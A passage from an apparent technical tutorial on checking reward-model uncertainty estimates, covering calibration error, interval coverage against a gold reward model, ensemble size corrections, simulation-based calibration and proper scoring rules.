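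A tester who suspects that the errors depend on whether a quotation is genuine can sort the comparisons accordingly. This would reveal that the 70% predictions correspond to observed frequencies of 90% for genuine quotations and 50% for invented ones. Multicalibration extends this check to every subgroup that an algorithm of limited complexity can identify. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, connect multicalibration to the practical test of training a second model to predict the first model's loss on each input. They prove that a second model can beat the first model's own estimate of its loss if and only if multicalibration fails. In the example, a prediction of 0.70 implies an expected log loss of 0.61. That is right on average, but the actual figures are 0.44 for genuine quotations and 0.78 for invented ones, so a second model that could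 distinguish them would do better. This test can expose errors in the probabilities that ECE misses, but it does not use the interval widths, so its result would be the same if they were ten times too large.

### Correct widths with miscalibrated probabilities

Intervals can also have the right coverage while the probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose annotators are indifferent between the two responses in every comparison, so every true gap is zero. The reward model was trained on little data, and its estimated gaps scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate of that standard deviation is correct, so its 90% intervals extend 1.64 to each side of the estimated gap and contain zero 90% of the time.

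The predicted probabilities depend only on the estimates. An estimate of 1.0 becomes a prediction of 73%, although annotators choose that response only half the time. Over all comparisons, the ECE is about 0.175, more than four times that of the overconfident model in the first table. A tester who judged uncertainty by ECE would reject this model and accept the overconfident one, whose intervals never contain the true value.

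The developer could recalibrate the probabilities by shrinking the estimates towards zero. Shrinking each estimate and its interval by the same factor would leave coverage at 90%, because the true gap here is zero. In general, though, such rescaling changes which intervals contain the true gap, so the developer has to check coverage again after recalibrating.

### An ensemble tested against known probabilities

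Gleave and Irving (2022) found good preference calibration but uninformative spreads in the same kind of ensemble. Their models were small by current standards, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and were all fine-tuned from versions of DeepMind's Gopher language model.

They first checked preference calibration on human comparisons of summaries, including about 51,000 held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries and 2,284 of summaries of news articles, which the models had not trained on. They sorted predictions into ten bins by the probability given to the favoured summary. The 417-million-parameter model's probabilities were close to how often people preferred that summary, and calibration improved with model size and the amount of training data. The models were well calibrated but not very accurate, agreeing with the human labels only 61–65% of the time on the Reddit test set.

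Then they let several strategies choose 4,096 comparisons to label. One picked the comparisons with predictions closest to 50%. Another, Thompson sampling, repeatedly chose an ensemble member at random and picked the data point to which that member gave the highest reward. Neither did significantly better than random choice, and nor did the strategy based on variance between members. For the first strategy, they suggested that a prediction near 50% often means that annotators disagree, so another label teaches the model little. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement among annotators or from what the model has yet to learn.

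These results could mean that the variance is a poor measure of uncertainty, that the strategies use it badly, or that all comparisons are about equally informative. To distinguish these explanations, Gleave and Irving replaced the annotators with an oracle labeller, a model trained on the full set of human comparisons. They drew labels at random from the oracle's predicted probabilities and trained an ensemble on part of the data. They therefore knew the true probability that had generated the label for every comparison.

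They measured the ensemble's error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. If the oracle's probability is 0.9 and the ensemble's is 0.7, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. They used the variance of the members' probabilities as the uncertainty estimate. They then ranked the comparisons by error and by variance and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation), which is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

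The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42, and increased modestly with model size. Training members on different random halves of the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving concluded that the uncertainty estimates were better than random but of low quality, explaining at most 13% of the variance in error. The 13% is the square of 0.36, so strictly it refers to the rankings and not to the errors. They cautioned that they tested only one task, summarisation, and did not try other methods of estimating uncertainty.

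They extrapolated from the increase with ensemble size and suggested that thousands of members might be enough. This seems optimistic. A standard deviation calculated from 3 members is typically off by about half, and one from 42 members by about a tenth. Going from 3 to 42 would therefore already have removed most of the sampling noise, and adding more members cannot remove errors that they all share.

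Both measurements also use probabilities rather than reward gaps. If the true gap is 0 and the ensemble estimates 2, the KL divergence is 0.43. If the true gap is 3 and the ensemble estimates 5, the gap is still off by 2, but the divergence is only 0.05. The variance of the probabilities also shrinks when one response is the clear favourite. Lopsided comparisons therefore tend to have both low error and low variance, and part of the 0.36 could come from this shared shrinkage rather than from a link between the spread of the estimated gap and its error.

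### Why a rank correlation does not measure coverage

Suppose the errors in three estimated gaps are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and the ensemble spreads are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The errors and spreads are in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, but intervals of ±1.64 spreads all miss the true gap. Multiplying every spread by ten makes all three intervals contain it, and multiplying by ten again makes them far too wide. The rank correlation is 1 each time, because multiplying all the spreads by the same number does not change their order.

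A low correlation doesn't prove that the widths are wrong either. Suppose the error in the gap is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the comparisons and 2 in the other half, and the reward model outputs these standard deviations exactly. Its 90% intervals then have exactly 90% coverage in each half. But the rank correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error is only 0.35, because many errors in the more uncertain half are small and some in the other half are large.

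This is almost the same as Gleave and Irving's best result. The match doesn't show that their ensemble had correct widths, because they measured error differently and nobody knows how much the true uncertainty varied in their data. But a correlation of 0.36 could come either from perfect widths that differ little between comparisons or from poor widths that differ a lot. Choosing which comparisons to label depends mostly on how the widths rank them, so the low correlation is a problem for that use in either case.

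### ECE as evidence for uncertainty estimates

Zhai and colleagues introduce ECE as their way of studying the reward model's "uncertainty quantification ability". They trained a single reward model, a plain ensemble of five low-rank adapters, and a diverse ensemble whose training loss pushes the adapters apart. They did this with a small OPT model (a language model from Meta) on Reddit summaries, and with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conversations with an assistant:

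| Base model | Training method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Single model | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| OPT | Plain ensemble | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| OPT | Diverse ensemble | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 | Single model | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 | Plain ensemble | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Llama 2 | Diverse ensemble | 0.720 | 0.485 |

The paper concludes that ensembles improve both accuracy and ECE, and that the diversity term further improves overall performance. With OPT, adding the diversity term left accuracy unchanged and worsened ECE by 0.001. The differences are larger with Llama 2, but ECE values near 0.5 are remarkably high, given that a model that rewards every response equally would score zero.

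The likely cause is the order of the responses. In the published ECE formula, the chosen response always comes first, and the bins depend on the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Nearly every bin then contains either only correct predictions or only wrong ones, so its accuracy is 1 or 0. If most predicted probabilities are close to 0.5, the ECE must be close to 0.5, however well calibrated the model is. This calculation can't produce a value above 0.5, so it doesn't explain the 0.515. The published formula for the preference probability also has a reversed sign, which would allow higher values if the code has the same error.

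Zhai and colleagues also rescale the gaps so that the largest one in the test set is about 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. If the largest gap was originally 9.2, this halves every gap, and a prediction of 88% becomes 73%. The ECE therefore depends on one extreme comparison. Even without these problems, the ECE would not test the standard deviation of the members' rewards for a response, which their method uses as a penalty, because the formula does not include it. Their plot of how uncertainty grows as training moves the policy away from its starting point is more relevant because it uses that standard deviation.

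*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* makes a similar argument with a reliability diagram. It compares probabilities based on the mean, minimum and maximum over three heads, and states that the minimum improves the model's ability to capture uncertainty. It acknowledges that the minimum is "technically mis-calibrated", with better results than predicted when the model is most certain. One would expect this from a deliberately cautious estimate, but the diagram doesn't show whether the estimate is cautious by the right amount. The minimum can also overstate the gap between two responses, because the gap between their lowest rewards can be larger than the average gap. In the earlier ensemble whose members put the gap at 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, the lowest rewards were −1.0 for A and −2.1 for B, a gap of 1.1 compared with an average of 1.0. The paper cites Gleave and Irving's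 weak correlation and suggests that summarisation may have been a special case, but it does not compare spread with error on its own data.

More recent work still relies on calibration. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) computes a posterior over a reward model's weights for simulated control tasks, and lists calibration among the method's advantages over other Bayesian methods. The method uses the posterior to choose the next comparison, picking the one whose label is expected to provide the most information about the weights. This expected information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it depends on the spread. For the two ensembles that both averaged 0.70, it is about 0.0002 bits for the narrow one and 0.1 bits for the wide one. Calibration cannot detect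 this difference, which is more than 400-fold. The paper's results on how quickly the model learns from the chosen comparisons are better evidence that the posterior is useful, but they don't test its coverage either.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that predicts a distribution over quality ratings, which the researchers group into bad, normal and good to calculate ECE. On RewardBench, ECE fell from 26.7% for the baseline to 5.2% for the best version, and accuracy rose from 70% to 91%. The paper takes the lower ECE only as evidence of calibrated confidence, which is reasonable. The 5.2% does not show how much the predictions would change with different training data.

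When choosing settings, *RewardUQ* first required an ECE of at most 0.05, then applied a separate limit to the calibration of the interval bounds, and ranked the remaining models by a score that takes the intervals into account. In the two model sizes it examined in detail, all the methods had an ECE below 0.1 and were similarly calibrated, so ECE alone would have given little reason to prefer one method over another.

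ECE is still worth measuring, because many uses of a reward model need only a good probability. For example, a developer can estimate how often annotators will prefer a new model's answers to an old one's by averaging the predicted probabilities, and the estimate will be about right if the reward model is calibrated on similar comparisons. A reliability diagram also shows whether the reward gaps are too large or too small for these annotators. If the model predicts 90% where people choose the favoured response 70% of the time, its gaps are too large on average, and narrow intervals around them must often miss. These checks require only held-out human labels, but counting how often the intervals contain the true gap requires knowing that gap. Gleave and Irving could calculate it for every comparison because their labels came from an oracle.

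## Running a coverage test against a gold reward model

A tester can count how often intervals contain the true reward gap by replacing the annotators with a gold reward model. The tester treats this model's scores as the true rewards and uses them to label the training comparisons. The best-known version of this set-up comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), where it was used to study what happens when a policy exploits the errors of an imperfect reward model. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. The paper compared average scores, not intervals, so a coverage test needs some changes to the design.

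### The protocol

1. Choose a gold reward model g, preferably larger than the models under test and from a different family. Collect prompts and generate two responses to each.
2. Choose a temperature T and draw each label at random, with P(A preferred to B) = σ((g(A) − g(B)) / T). A higher T makes the labels noisier.
3. Train the ensemble, or fit the posterior, on these labels exactly as one would on human labels.
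4. Divide the gold gaps by T. The true gap is Δ = (g(A) − g(B)) / T, because this is the number that Bradley–Terry training estimates.
5. Take fresh prompts, generate one pair of responses for each, and compute an interval for each reward gap from the members' gaps or the posterior.
6. Count the share of intervals that contain Δ, at several nominal levels such as 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%.
7. Draw new labels, retrain everything and repeat steps 3 to 6, ideally ten times or more.

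The temperature should make the labels about as noisy as human ones. If the gold gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.4, two independent labels for the same pair agree about 64% of the time at T = 1, within the 60–75% typical of human annotators.

### Why the labels have to be noisy

Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They mention in a footnote that they also tried sampling the labels but got noisier results. A coverage test needs sampled labels, because deterministic ones contain only the order of the gold scores and not the distances between them.

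Suppose a reward model already orders every training pair correctly. Multiplying all its rewards by ten then lowers the loss on every pair. For a pair whose rewards differ by 1, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.00005. No finite scale is best, so the size of the rewards depends on when training stops and how strongly the developer penalises large weights. In practice the model gets some pairs wrong, which limits the scale, but then the reward gap reflects how often the model errs. If it orders 90% of a certain kind of pair correctly, the best-fitting gap for that kind is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, whether the gold scores differ by 0.5 or by 5. Intervals around such gaps can't be meaningfully compared with the gold gaps, because the units of the model's rewards are unknown.

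Gao and colleagues knew that their labels left out the gold model's confidence. After the experiments, they multiplied each reward model's outputs by the factor that minimised cross-entropy on held-out soft labels, which give the gold model's probability instead of a winner. This is reasonable for comparing average scores, but it would not fix a coverage test, because a single factor can't restore the score gap within each pair. The factor also depends on the model's accuracy. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors most, so the fit shrinks an inaccurate model's gaps more than an accurate one's.

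Adding label noise doesn't help if the error rate ignores the size of the gold reward gap. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some experiments, mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between annotators. If the errors are equally likely on every pair, the response with the higher gold score wins 75% of the time, however large the gap. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is then 1.10 for every pair, so the labels set the scale of the rewards but don't show how much further apart some pairs are than others. Gleave and Irving sampled labels from their oracle's probabilities, as the protocol requires.

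### How precise the measured coverage is

With 500 independent pairs and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points. A measured rate of 88% would be compatible with correct coverage, but 85% would not.

This calculation fails if the pairs come from one trained ensemble, because its errors on different pairs are linked. Let ρ be the correlation between a hit on one pair and a hit on another. The standard error for m pairs is then

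√( p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ),

where p is the true coverage. Even a small ρ matters. With ρ = 0.05 and 500 pairs, the standard error is 6.8 points, as if the tester had only 19 independent pairs. With a million pairs it would still be 6.7 points.

A tester can account for variation between training runs by retraining the ensemble several times and treating each run as one observation. Suppose a tester trains eight ensembles on eight draws of the labels, tests each on 500 pairs, and measures coverage of 71%, 75%, 76%, 79%, 81%, 84%, 86% and 88%. The average is 80% and the standard deviation is 5.9 points, so the standard error is 5.9/√8, or 2.1 points. Treating the 4,000 results as independent would give a standard error of 0.6 points, which is far too small.

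Relabelling the same comparisons captures only the random variation in the labels. If the tester also wants to include the variation from which prompts were sampled, each repetition needs new prompts too. The test pairs should come from different prompts because pairs from the same prompt can share errors. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs, for example, and an error in one response's reward affects nine of them.

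### What a perfect small ensemble would score

An ensemble of five can have coverage well below 90% even if nothing is wrong with it. In the ideal case, the true gap Δ behaves like one more member's gap, meaning that Δ and the n members' gaps are all independent draws from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The mean m of the members has variance σ²/n, so the difference Δ − m has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). For five members that is 1.2σ². The tester doesn't know σ and uses the ensemble spread s, calculated by dividing by n − 1. The ratio

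(Δ − m) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

then follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval m ± 1.645s contains Δ when this ratio is between −1.645/√1.2 and 1.645/√1.2, or ±1.50. With four degrees of freedom, the probability of that is 79%. If σ were known, it would be 87%, so most of the shortfall comes from estimating a standard deviation from five numbers.

The range from the lowest to the highest member does worse. The five members and the true gap are six draws from one distribution, so the true gap is equally likely to have any of the six ranks. It falls outside the range if it is the lowest or the highest, which happens two times in six. Coverage is therefore 4/6, or 67%, for any continuous distribution.

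To get 90%, the tester replaces 1.645 with the matching t value and includes the extra factor:

m ± t × √(1 + 1/n) × s.

With five members, t is 2.13 and the multiplier becomes 2.34. The table gives the results for ensemble sizes that researchers have used for reward models:

| Members | Coverage of mean ± 1.645 spreads | Coverage of lowest-to-highest range | Multiplier needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
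| 3 | 71% | 50% | 3.37 |
| 5 | 79% | 67% | 2.34 |
| 8 | 84% | 78% | 2.01 |
| 20 | 88% | 90% | 1.77 |

The eight retrained ensembles in the example averaged 80% coverage. If each had five members and the intervals used 1.645 spreads, that result would give no reason to doubt the spreads, because the expected coverage would be 79%. Zhai and colleagues divide by n when they calculate the spread, which would lower the expected coverage to 75%.

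The t correction fixes only the shortfall in coverage that comes from having few ensemble members. It doesn't fix errors that all the members share, because it assumes the true gap behaves like one more member's prediction, and shared errors break that assumption.

### Finding out what is wrong with the widths

A coverage curve, which plots measured coverage against the nominal level, gives more information than a single coverage rate, which can't distinguish intervals that are too narrow from intervals in the wrong place. If a large ensemble's spreads are half the correct size and its errors are normal, measured coverage at nominal levels of 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% is 26%, 48%, 59% and 67%. If coverage is correct at 50% but too low at 95%, the typical width is right and large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

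A rank histogram uses the same symmetry as the 67% figure. For each pair, the tester counts how many members' estimates of the gap fall below its true value. With five members, each count from 0 to 5 should occur in a sixth of the pairs. If the estimates are too close together, the true gap often lies outside their range and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too far apart, the histogram peaks in the middle.

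A slope in the rank histogram indicates bias, but for reward gaps the slope can easily cancel out, because swapping responses A and B reverses the rank. To prevent this, the tester has to order each pair by something that doesn't depend on the ensemble. For example, if the longer response always comes first, too many low ranks for the gold gap show that the ensemble members overrate long responses.

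Two numbers summarise the size of the problem. The first compares squared errors with the squared errors that the spread predicts:

R = average of (Δ − m)² / average of s²(1 + 1/n).

R should be 1. It needs no t correction, because s² is right on average even when individual values are too high or too low, but a few very large errors can dominate R. The second measure is k, the factor by which the tester must multiply the spread to restore nominal coverage. To find k for a 90% interval, the tester divides each absolute error by the half-width of its interval and takes the 90th percentile of the results. If that percentile is 2, the intervals need to be twice as wide. When the errors are normal and every spread is too small by the same factor, k is the square root of R.

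Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, reports both numbers for ensembles that predict the movements of a four-legged robot. The true movements are known from recordings, though the ensembles are not reward models. Singh tested a published ensemble of five and trained others for comparison. In the table, k is the number for which an interval of ±k times the spread contains the true value 68% of the time.

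| Ensemble of five | R, one step ahead | k, one step ahead | k, 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 174 | 6.6 | 31 |
| Singh's, with a shared network | 7.6 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Singh's, trained independently | 2.6 | not measured | not measured |

For the second ensemble, the square root of R is 2.8, close to k, as expected if all the spreads were too small by a similar factor. For the published model it is 13, twice k, so a minority of large errors probably accounts for much of R. Even a perfect ensemble would need a k of 1.25 with only five members, but the measured values are well above that.

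The members of the published model are small heads on one network, and they share 89% of their parameters. Many reward-model ensembles have the same design. Ensembles whose members were trained independently had an R much closer to 1, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may not fully explain the difference.

At 100 steps, intervals of ±1 spread around the published model's predictions contained the true value only 4.6% of the time, although the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90. The software fed the ensemble members' average prediction back to all of them at each step, so their differences never accumulated. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

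Singh compares these rates with the 68% expected from a normal distribution, which is too strict for small ensembles. The t calculation gives a perfect ensemble 59% coverage at ±1 spread with five members and 52% with three. Singh's independently trained ensembles, with each member continuing from its own predictions, covered 60% with five members and 48% with three. Small ensemble size may therefore explain most of the shortfall from 68% at 100 steps, but it does not explain the R of 2.6 at one step.

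Singh also tried to fix the published model by fitting a separate k for each number of steps on nine recorded episodes and testing it on the tenth. This brought the coverage of ±1 spread to within ten percentage points of 68% at every number of steps, but at 100 steps, ±2 spreads covered 84% instead of 95%. Singh attributes this gap to heavy tails in the errors. The number of ensemble members explains only part of it, because a perfect ensemble of five, rescaled in the same way, would cover 92%. Anyone who rescales reward intervals should therefore fit k on one set of pairs and check coverage at several nominal levels on another.

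The small number of repetitions also limited Singh's conclusions. Some comparisons used only four independent recordings, and even if one method does better on all four, an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 1/8. The same limit applies to retrained reward models, so a tester comparing two methods needs at least six retrainings to get a p-value below 0.05.

### Drawing the gold reward from the prior

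A gold reward model supplies only one set of true rewards, and a correct Bayesian method can produce intervals that miss them. In the earlier example, the prior for a gap and the error in the labels' estimate both have a variance of 1. If the true gap is 0 and the labels give an estimate of 2.5, the correct 90% credible interval runs from 0.09 to 2.41 and misses the true gap. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 produces an interval from −2.43 to 4.93, which contains the true gap, so the faulty program looks better in this one simulation.

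Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use a similar example to argue for many truths instead of one. Simulation-based calibration extends the earlier check, which draws the true reward from the method's own prior, by recording ranks instead of counting hits. For a linear head on a frozen embedding, the steps are:

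1. Draw a set of weights from the prior and treat the resulting rewards as the truth.
2. Draw labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of those rewards.
3. Compute the posterior from the labels and draw L samples of the reward gap from it.
4. Count how many of the samples lie below the true gap.
5. Repeat with new weights and make a histogram of the counts.

Talts and colleagues prove that if the posterior is correct, every count from 0 to L is equally likely. The true gap and the samples come from the same distribution conditional on the labels, so the true gap is equally likely to have any rank among them. The shapes of a histogram of these counts mean the same thing as in an ensemble's rank histogram.

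"Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration" recommends about 20 simulations per histogram bar. With 63 samples per fit, the number of samples below the true value can range from 0 to 63. The tester can group these 64 possible counts into 16 bars, so the test needs about 320 fits. That takes little compute for a linear head but a great deal for a full language model. A plain ensemble also has no explicit prior from which to draw the true parameters.

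The test would detect the shortcut in *RewardUQ*'s Laplace method, which more than halved the posterior width in the earlier example with 100 pairs. At that width, a 90% interval would contain the true value only about 56% of the time, and the histogram would be clearly U-shaped.

The result depends on which quantities the tester ranks, as stated in the subtitle of *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation: The Choice of Test Quantities Shapes Sensitivity* (2022). Ranking the weights one at a time would miss a posterior that has the right width for each weight but the wrong correlations between weights. Ranking reward gaps, which combine many weights, could reveal this error. A program that ignored the labels and returned the prior would pass with either choice, because the truth and the samples would all be draws from the prior.

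Talts and colleagues stress that simulation-based calibration checks only the computation. A posterior that fails it was computed incorrectly. If the posterior passes but fails the gold test, the likely cause is the prior or the embedding. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes testing against one truth and simulation-based calibration as two ends of a spectrum.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes an intermediate version that tests the computation given the observed data. A prior for reward weights is often very broad, and many of the rewards it generates look nothing like human preferences. A method could fail on those rewards and still work on the observed data, or the reverse.

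### Published coverage rates

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do report coverage of a known reward, in a simulation with no language model. The "prompts" and "responses" are random numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of three features computed from them. The simulated annotators differ in how reliably they choose the better response, and the method estimates the reward weights and this reliability together. The intervals use a normal approximation that becomes exact as the number of comparisons grows. Liu and colleagues checked nominal 95% intervals at four fixed points:

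| Comparisons in the training data | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91.7% | 94.3% |
| 400 | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| 600 | 94.9% | 95.3% |

The paper concludes that the coverage rates agree well with the nominal level, which is true with 600 comparisons. With 400 comparisons, the rates fall short. If they are averages over 2,000 trials, as the rates for the weights are, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so the shortfall is not due to chance. But it is small for a method that relies on large samples.

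These are intervals for the reward of a single response, which comparisons can't normally determine. They can here because every feature is zero when the "response" is zero, which fixes that response's reward at zero for every prompt. Each interval is therefore for the difference in reward between a response and the zero response.

When Liu and colleagues apply the method to real language models, they compute an interval for the gap between two answers' rewards by adding the variances of the two estimated rewards. They argue that the answers are independent because they come from different language models. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated. Two answers with the same embedding would have a gap of exactly zero, yet the formula would still give a wide interval. In one of their examples, the estimated rewards are 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval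 for the gap runs from −1.138 to 1.183. The simulations did not test this formula, and the real data have no known reward to check it against.

Comparable results for language models are hard to find. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites several methods that compute a confidence interval for each language model's overall score. For the reward of individual responses, it cites Liu and colleagues.

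Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a solution. Their target is the probability that a language model will reach the correct answer from a given step, which a tester can estimate by having the model finish the solution many times. *Know What You Don't Know*, by Park and colleagues, used eight continuations, or rollouts, per step. They fine-tuned process reward models to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate, so the range between the 10% and 90% quantiles is an 80% interval. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 0.28 to 0.09 for the smallest language model. That figure, like the others in the main results, assesses the median prediction, so it does not show how often the 80% interval contained the success rate.

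Measuring coverage of the true success rate would require more rollouts. Suppose the true rate is 50% and the interval runs from 40% to 60%. The interval contains the true rate, but eight rollouts give exactly four successes only 27% of the time, and any other count puts the estimated rate outside the interval. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026), a paper on general statistical methods, had a milder version of this problem. It approximated its true values by simulation, found that this made measured coverage too low, and reported adjusted rates as well.

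Training on the same noisy rates has the opposite effect on the intervals. Even if a process reward model could determine that the true success rate was exactly 50%, the 10% and 90% quantiles of eight rollouts would be two and six successes. The model would learn an interval from 25% to 75%, which describes the results of the next eight rollouts but is far too wide for the success rate itself.

A search turned up no published coverage rate for an ensemble of language reward models. Several studies had what they needed to compute one but measured something else. Coste and colleagues reported the gold scores of their policies' responses. Zhai and colleagues plotted the ensemble spread alongside the gold reward. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models on a gold model's labels and measured the correlation between their disagreement and the gold score. It was −0.05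 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses that the method had generated to provoke disagreement. Strong disagreement was therefore a sign of a bad response, but the correlation gives little information about the size of the error in the reward.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, come closest. They prove that, with a chosen probability, the true reward differs from the estimate by at most

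b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e) + constant,

where e is the response's embedding and M summarises the embeddings in the training data. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. The preprint version, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), describes a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter reward models. The uncertainty generally rose during training as the estimated and gold rewards moved apart, and the method did better than ensembles of three with a similar total size. However, the uncertainty estimate omits the constant, and b depends on the data and the chosen probability. Without values for both, the interval has no endpoints, and nobody can count hits.

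A 100% success rate can also be uninformative. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* computed error bounds for a panel of four reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. All the bounds held, but with only 80 pairs, the allowance for sampling error was so large that every bound reached the maximum possible error, so no result could have violated it. The paper calls the pass rate trivial and "not coverage".

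### What a gold model leaves out

The gold reward model is also a neural network trained on human comparisons, so it may make the same errors as the models under test. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and Zhang and colleagues built both from LLaMA. If a model family tends to fail to penalize invented quotations, the gold model gives them high rewards, the models under test learn to do the same, and the test counts the result as correct. Measured coverage is therefore likely to be higher than coverage of actual human preferences. Coste and colleagues used different families, with a gold model from the AlpacaFarm project and Pythia models under test. This reduces the shared errors but may not eliminate them, because language models are trained on similar text.

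Coste and colleagues explain that a larger gold model makes the test harder because it imitates how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Still, the difference in complexity between a 7-billion-parameter network and a smaller one may be a poor guide to the difference between human preferences and either network.

Drawing the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula also guarantees that one reward function underlies every choice and that the noise has exactly the form that training assumes. Human annotators may violate these assumptions by having circular preferences, disagreeing systematically or making more mistakes on long responses. An interval that fails in this simulation is unlikely to do better on human data, but success shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

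The tester can add some of the complications back. Liu and colleagues' simulated annotators differ in reliability, and the tester could also let the temperature depend on the annotator or on the length of the response. Using two gold models to represent two groups of annotators would be more realistic still, but then the tester has to decide what counts as the true gap. If half the annotators have a gap of 3 and the other half a gap of −1, the average gap is 1. But the annotators as a whole choose A 61% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45. An interval from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore covers the true gap if the tester defines it by the overall choice rate, but not if the tester defines it as the average.

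## Proper scoring rules for reward intervals

A method can have correct coverage and still provide no information about the reward. Suppose it randomly picks nine out of ten comparisons, gives each of them the whole number line as its interval, and gives the tenth an empty interval. The whole line always contains the true reward gap and the empty interval never does, so coverage is exactly 90%. To rule out such methods, a tester also has to measure how wide the intervals are and how far they miss. A scoring rule combines these measurements into one number.

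### Sharpness and propriety

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, distinguish calibration, the statistical agreement between forecasts and observations, from sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so an interval from 0.8 to 1.2 is sharper than one from −1 to 3 whatever the true value is. In their view, forecasts should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

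This aim can go wrong if calibration means only average coverage. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process in which each new value is normally distributed, with a standard deviation that changes at every step. They compared three 95% intervals over 100,000 steps:

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the current standard deviation | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
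| Same at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest interval saves width by shrinking to a single point when the standard deviation is largest, because covering the next value is most expensive there. A reward model that did this would claim certainty about the comparisons it knew least about. Coverage and average width both fail to reveal the problem, but the interval score, defined below, ranks the first interval ahead of it. (The published scores are about twice what the formula gives for these widths, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

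The interval score works because it is proper. Let S(F, Δ) be the penalty for forecasting the distribution F when the true value is Δ. S is proper if, whenever Δ comes from a distribution G, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than G. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, where higher is better, but most of the more recent literature uses penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The scores below are penalties unless stated otherwise.

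The log score is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The proof that it is proper takes two lines. Let outcome i have true probability qᵢ and forecast probability pᵢ. The expected penalty for forecasting p, minus that for forecasting q, is

−Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≥ −Σ qᵢ (pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≥ 0,

where the sums run over outcomes with qᵢ > 0. The first inequality holds because ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, so the score is strictly proper. The difference on the left is the KL divergence between the two distributions. If annotators prefer A 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.61 and a forecast of 90% has one of 0.76.

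Some scores that look sensible are not proper. Gneiting and Raftery show this with 16,015 air pressure forecasts from a five-member weather ensemble. They used normal distributions centred on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation of r times the ensemble spread, and looked for the r with the best average score. The ensemble's typical error was 1.55 times its typical spread, so r should be above 1. Two improper scores, the forecast density at the observed value and the forecast probability of the range within one millibar of it, were best at r = 0.05 and r = 0.02 respectively, which would make the forecasts far too confident. The sum of the squared error and the forecast variance is also improper, since a forecaster can always reduce it by claiming a variance of zero.

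### Three scores for a known reward gap

When the labels come from a gold reward model, the tester knows the true gap Δ for every comparison. Suppose that the reward model's forecast for the gap is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and let z = (Δ − m)/s. The log score now uses the forecast's density at Δ:

log score = ln s + z²/2 + 0.92.

The first term grows with the width and the second with the size of the miss. The constant is ½ ln 2π.

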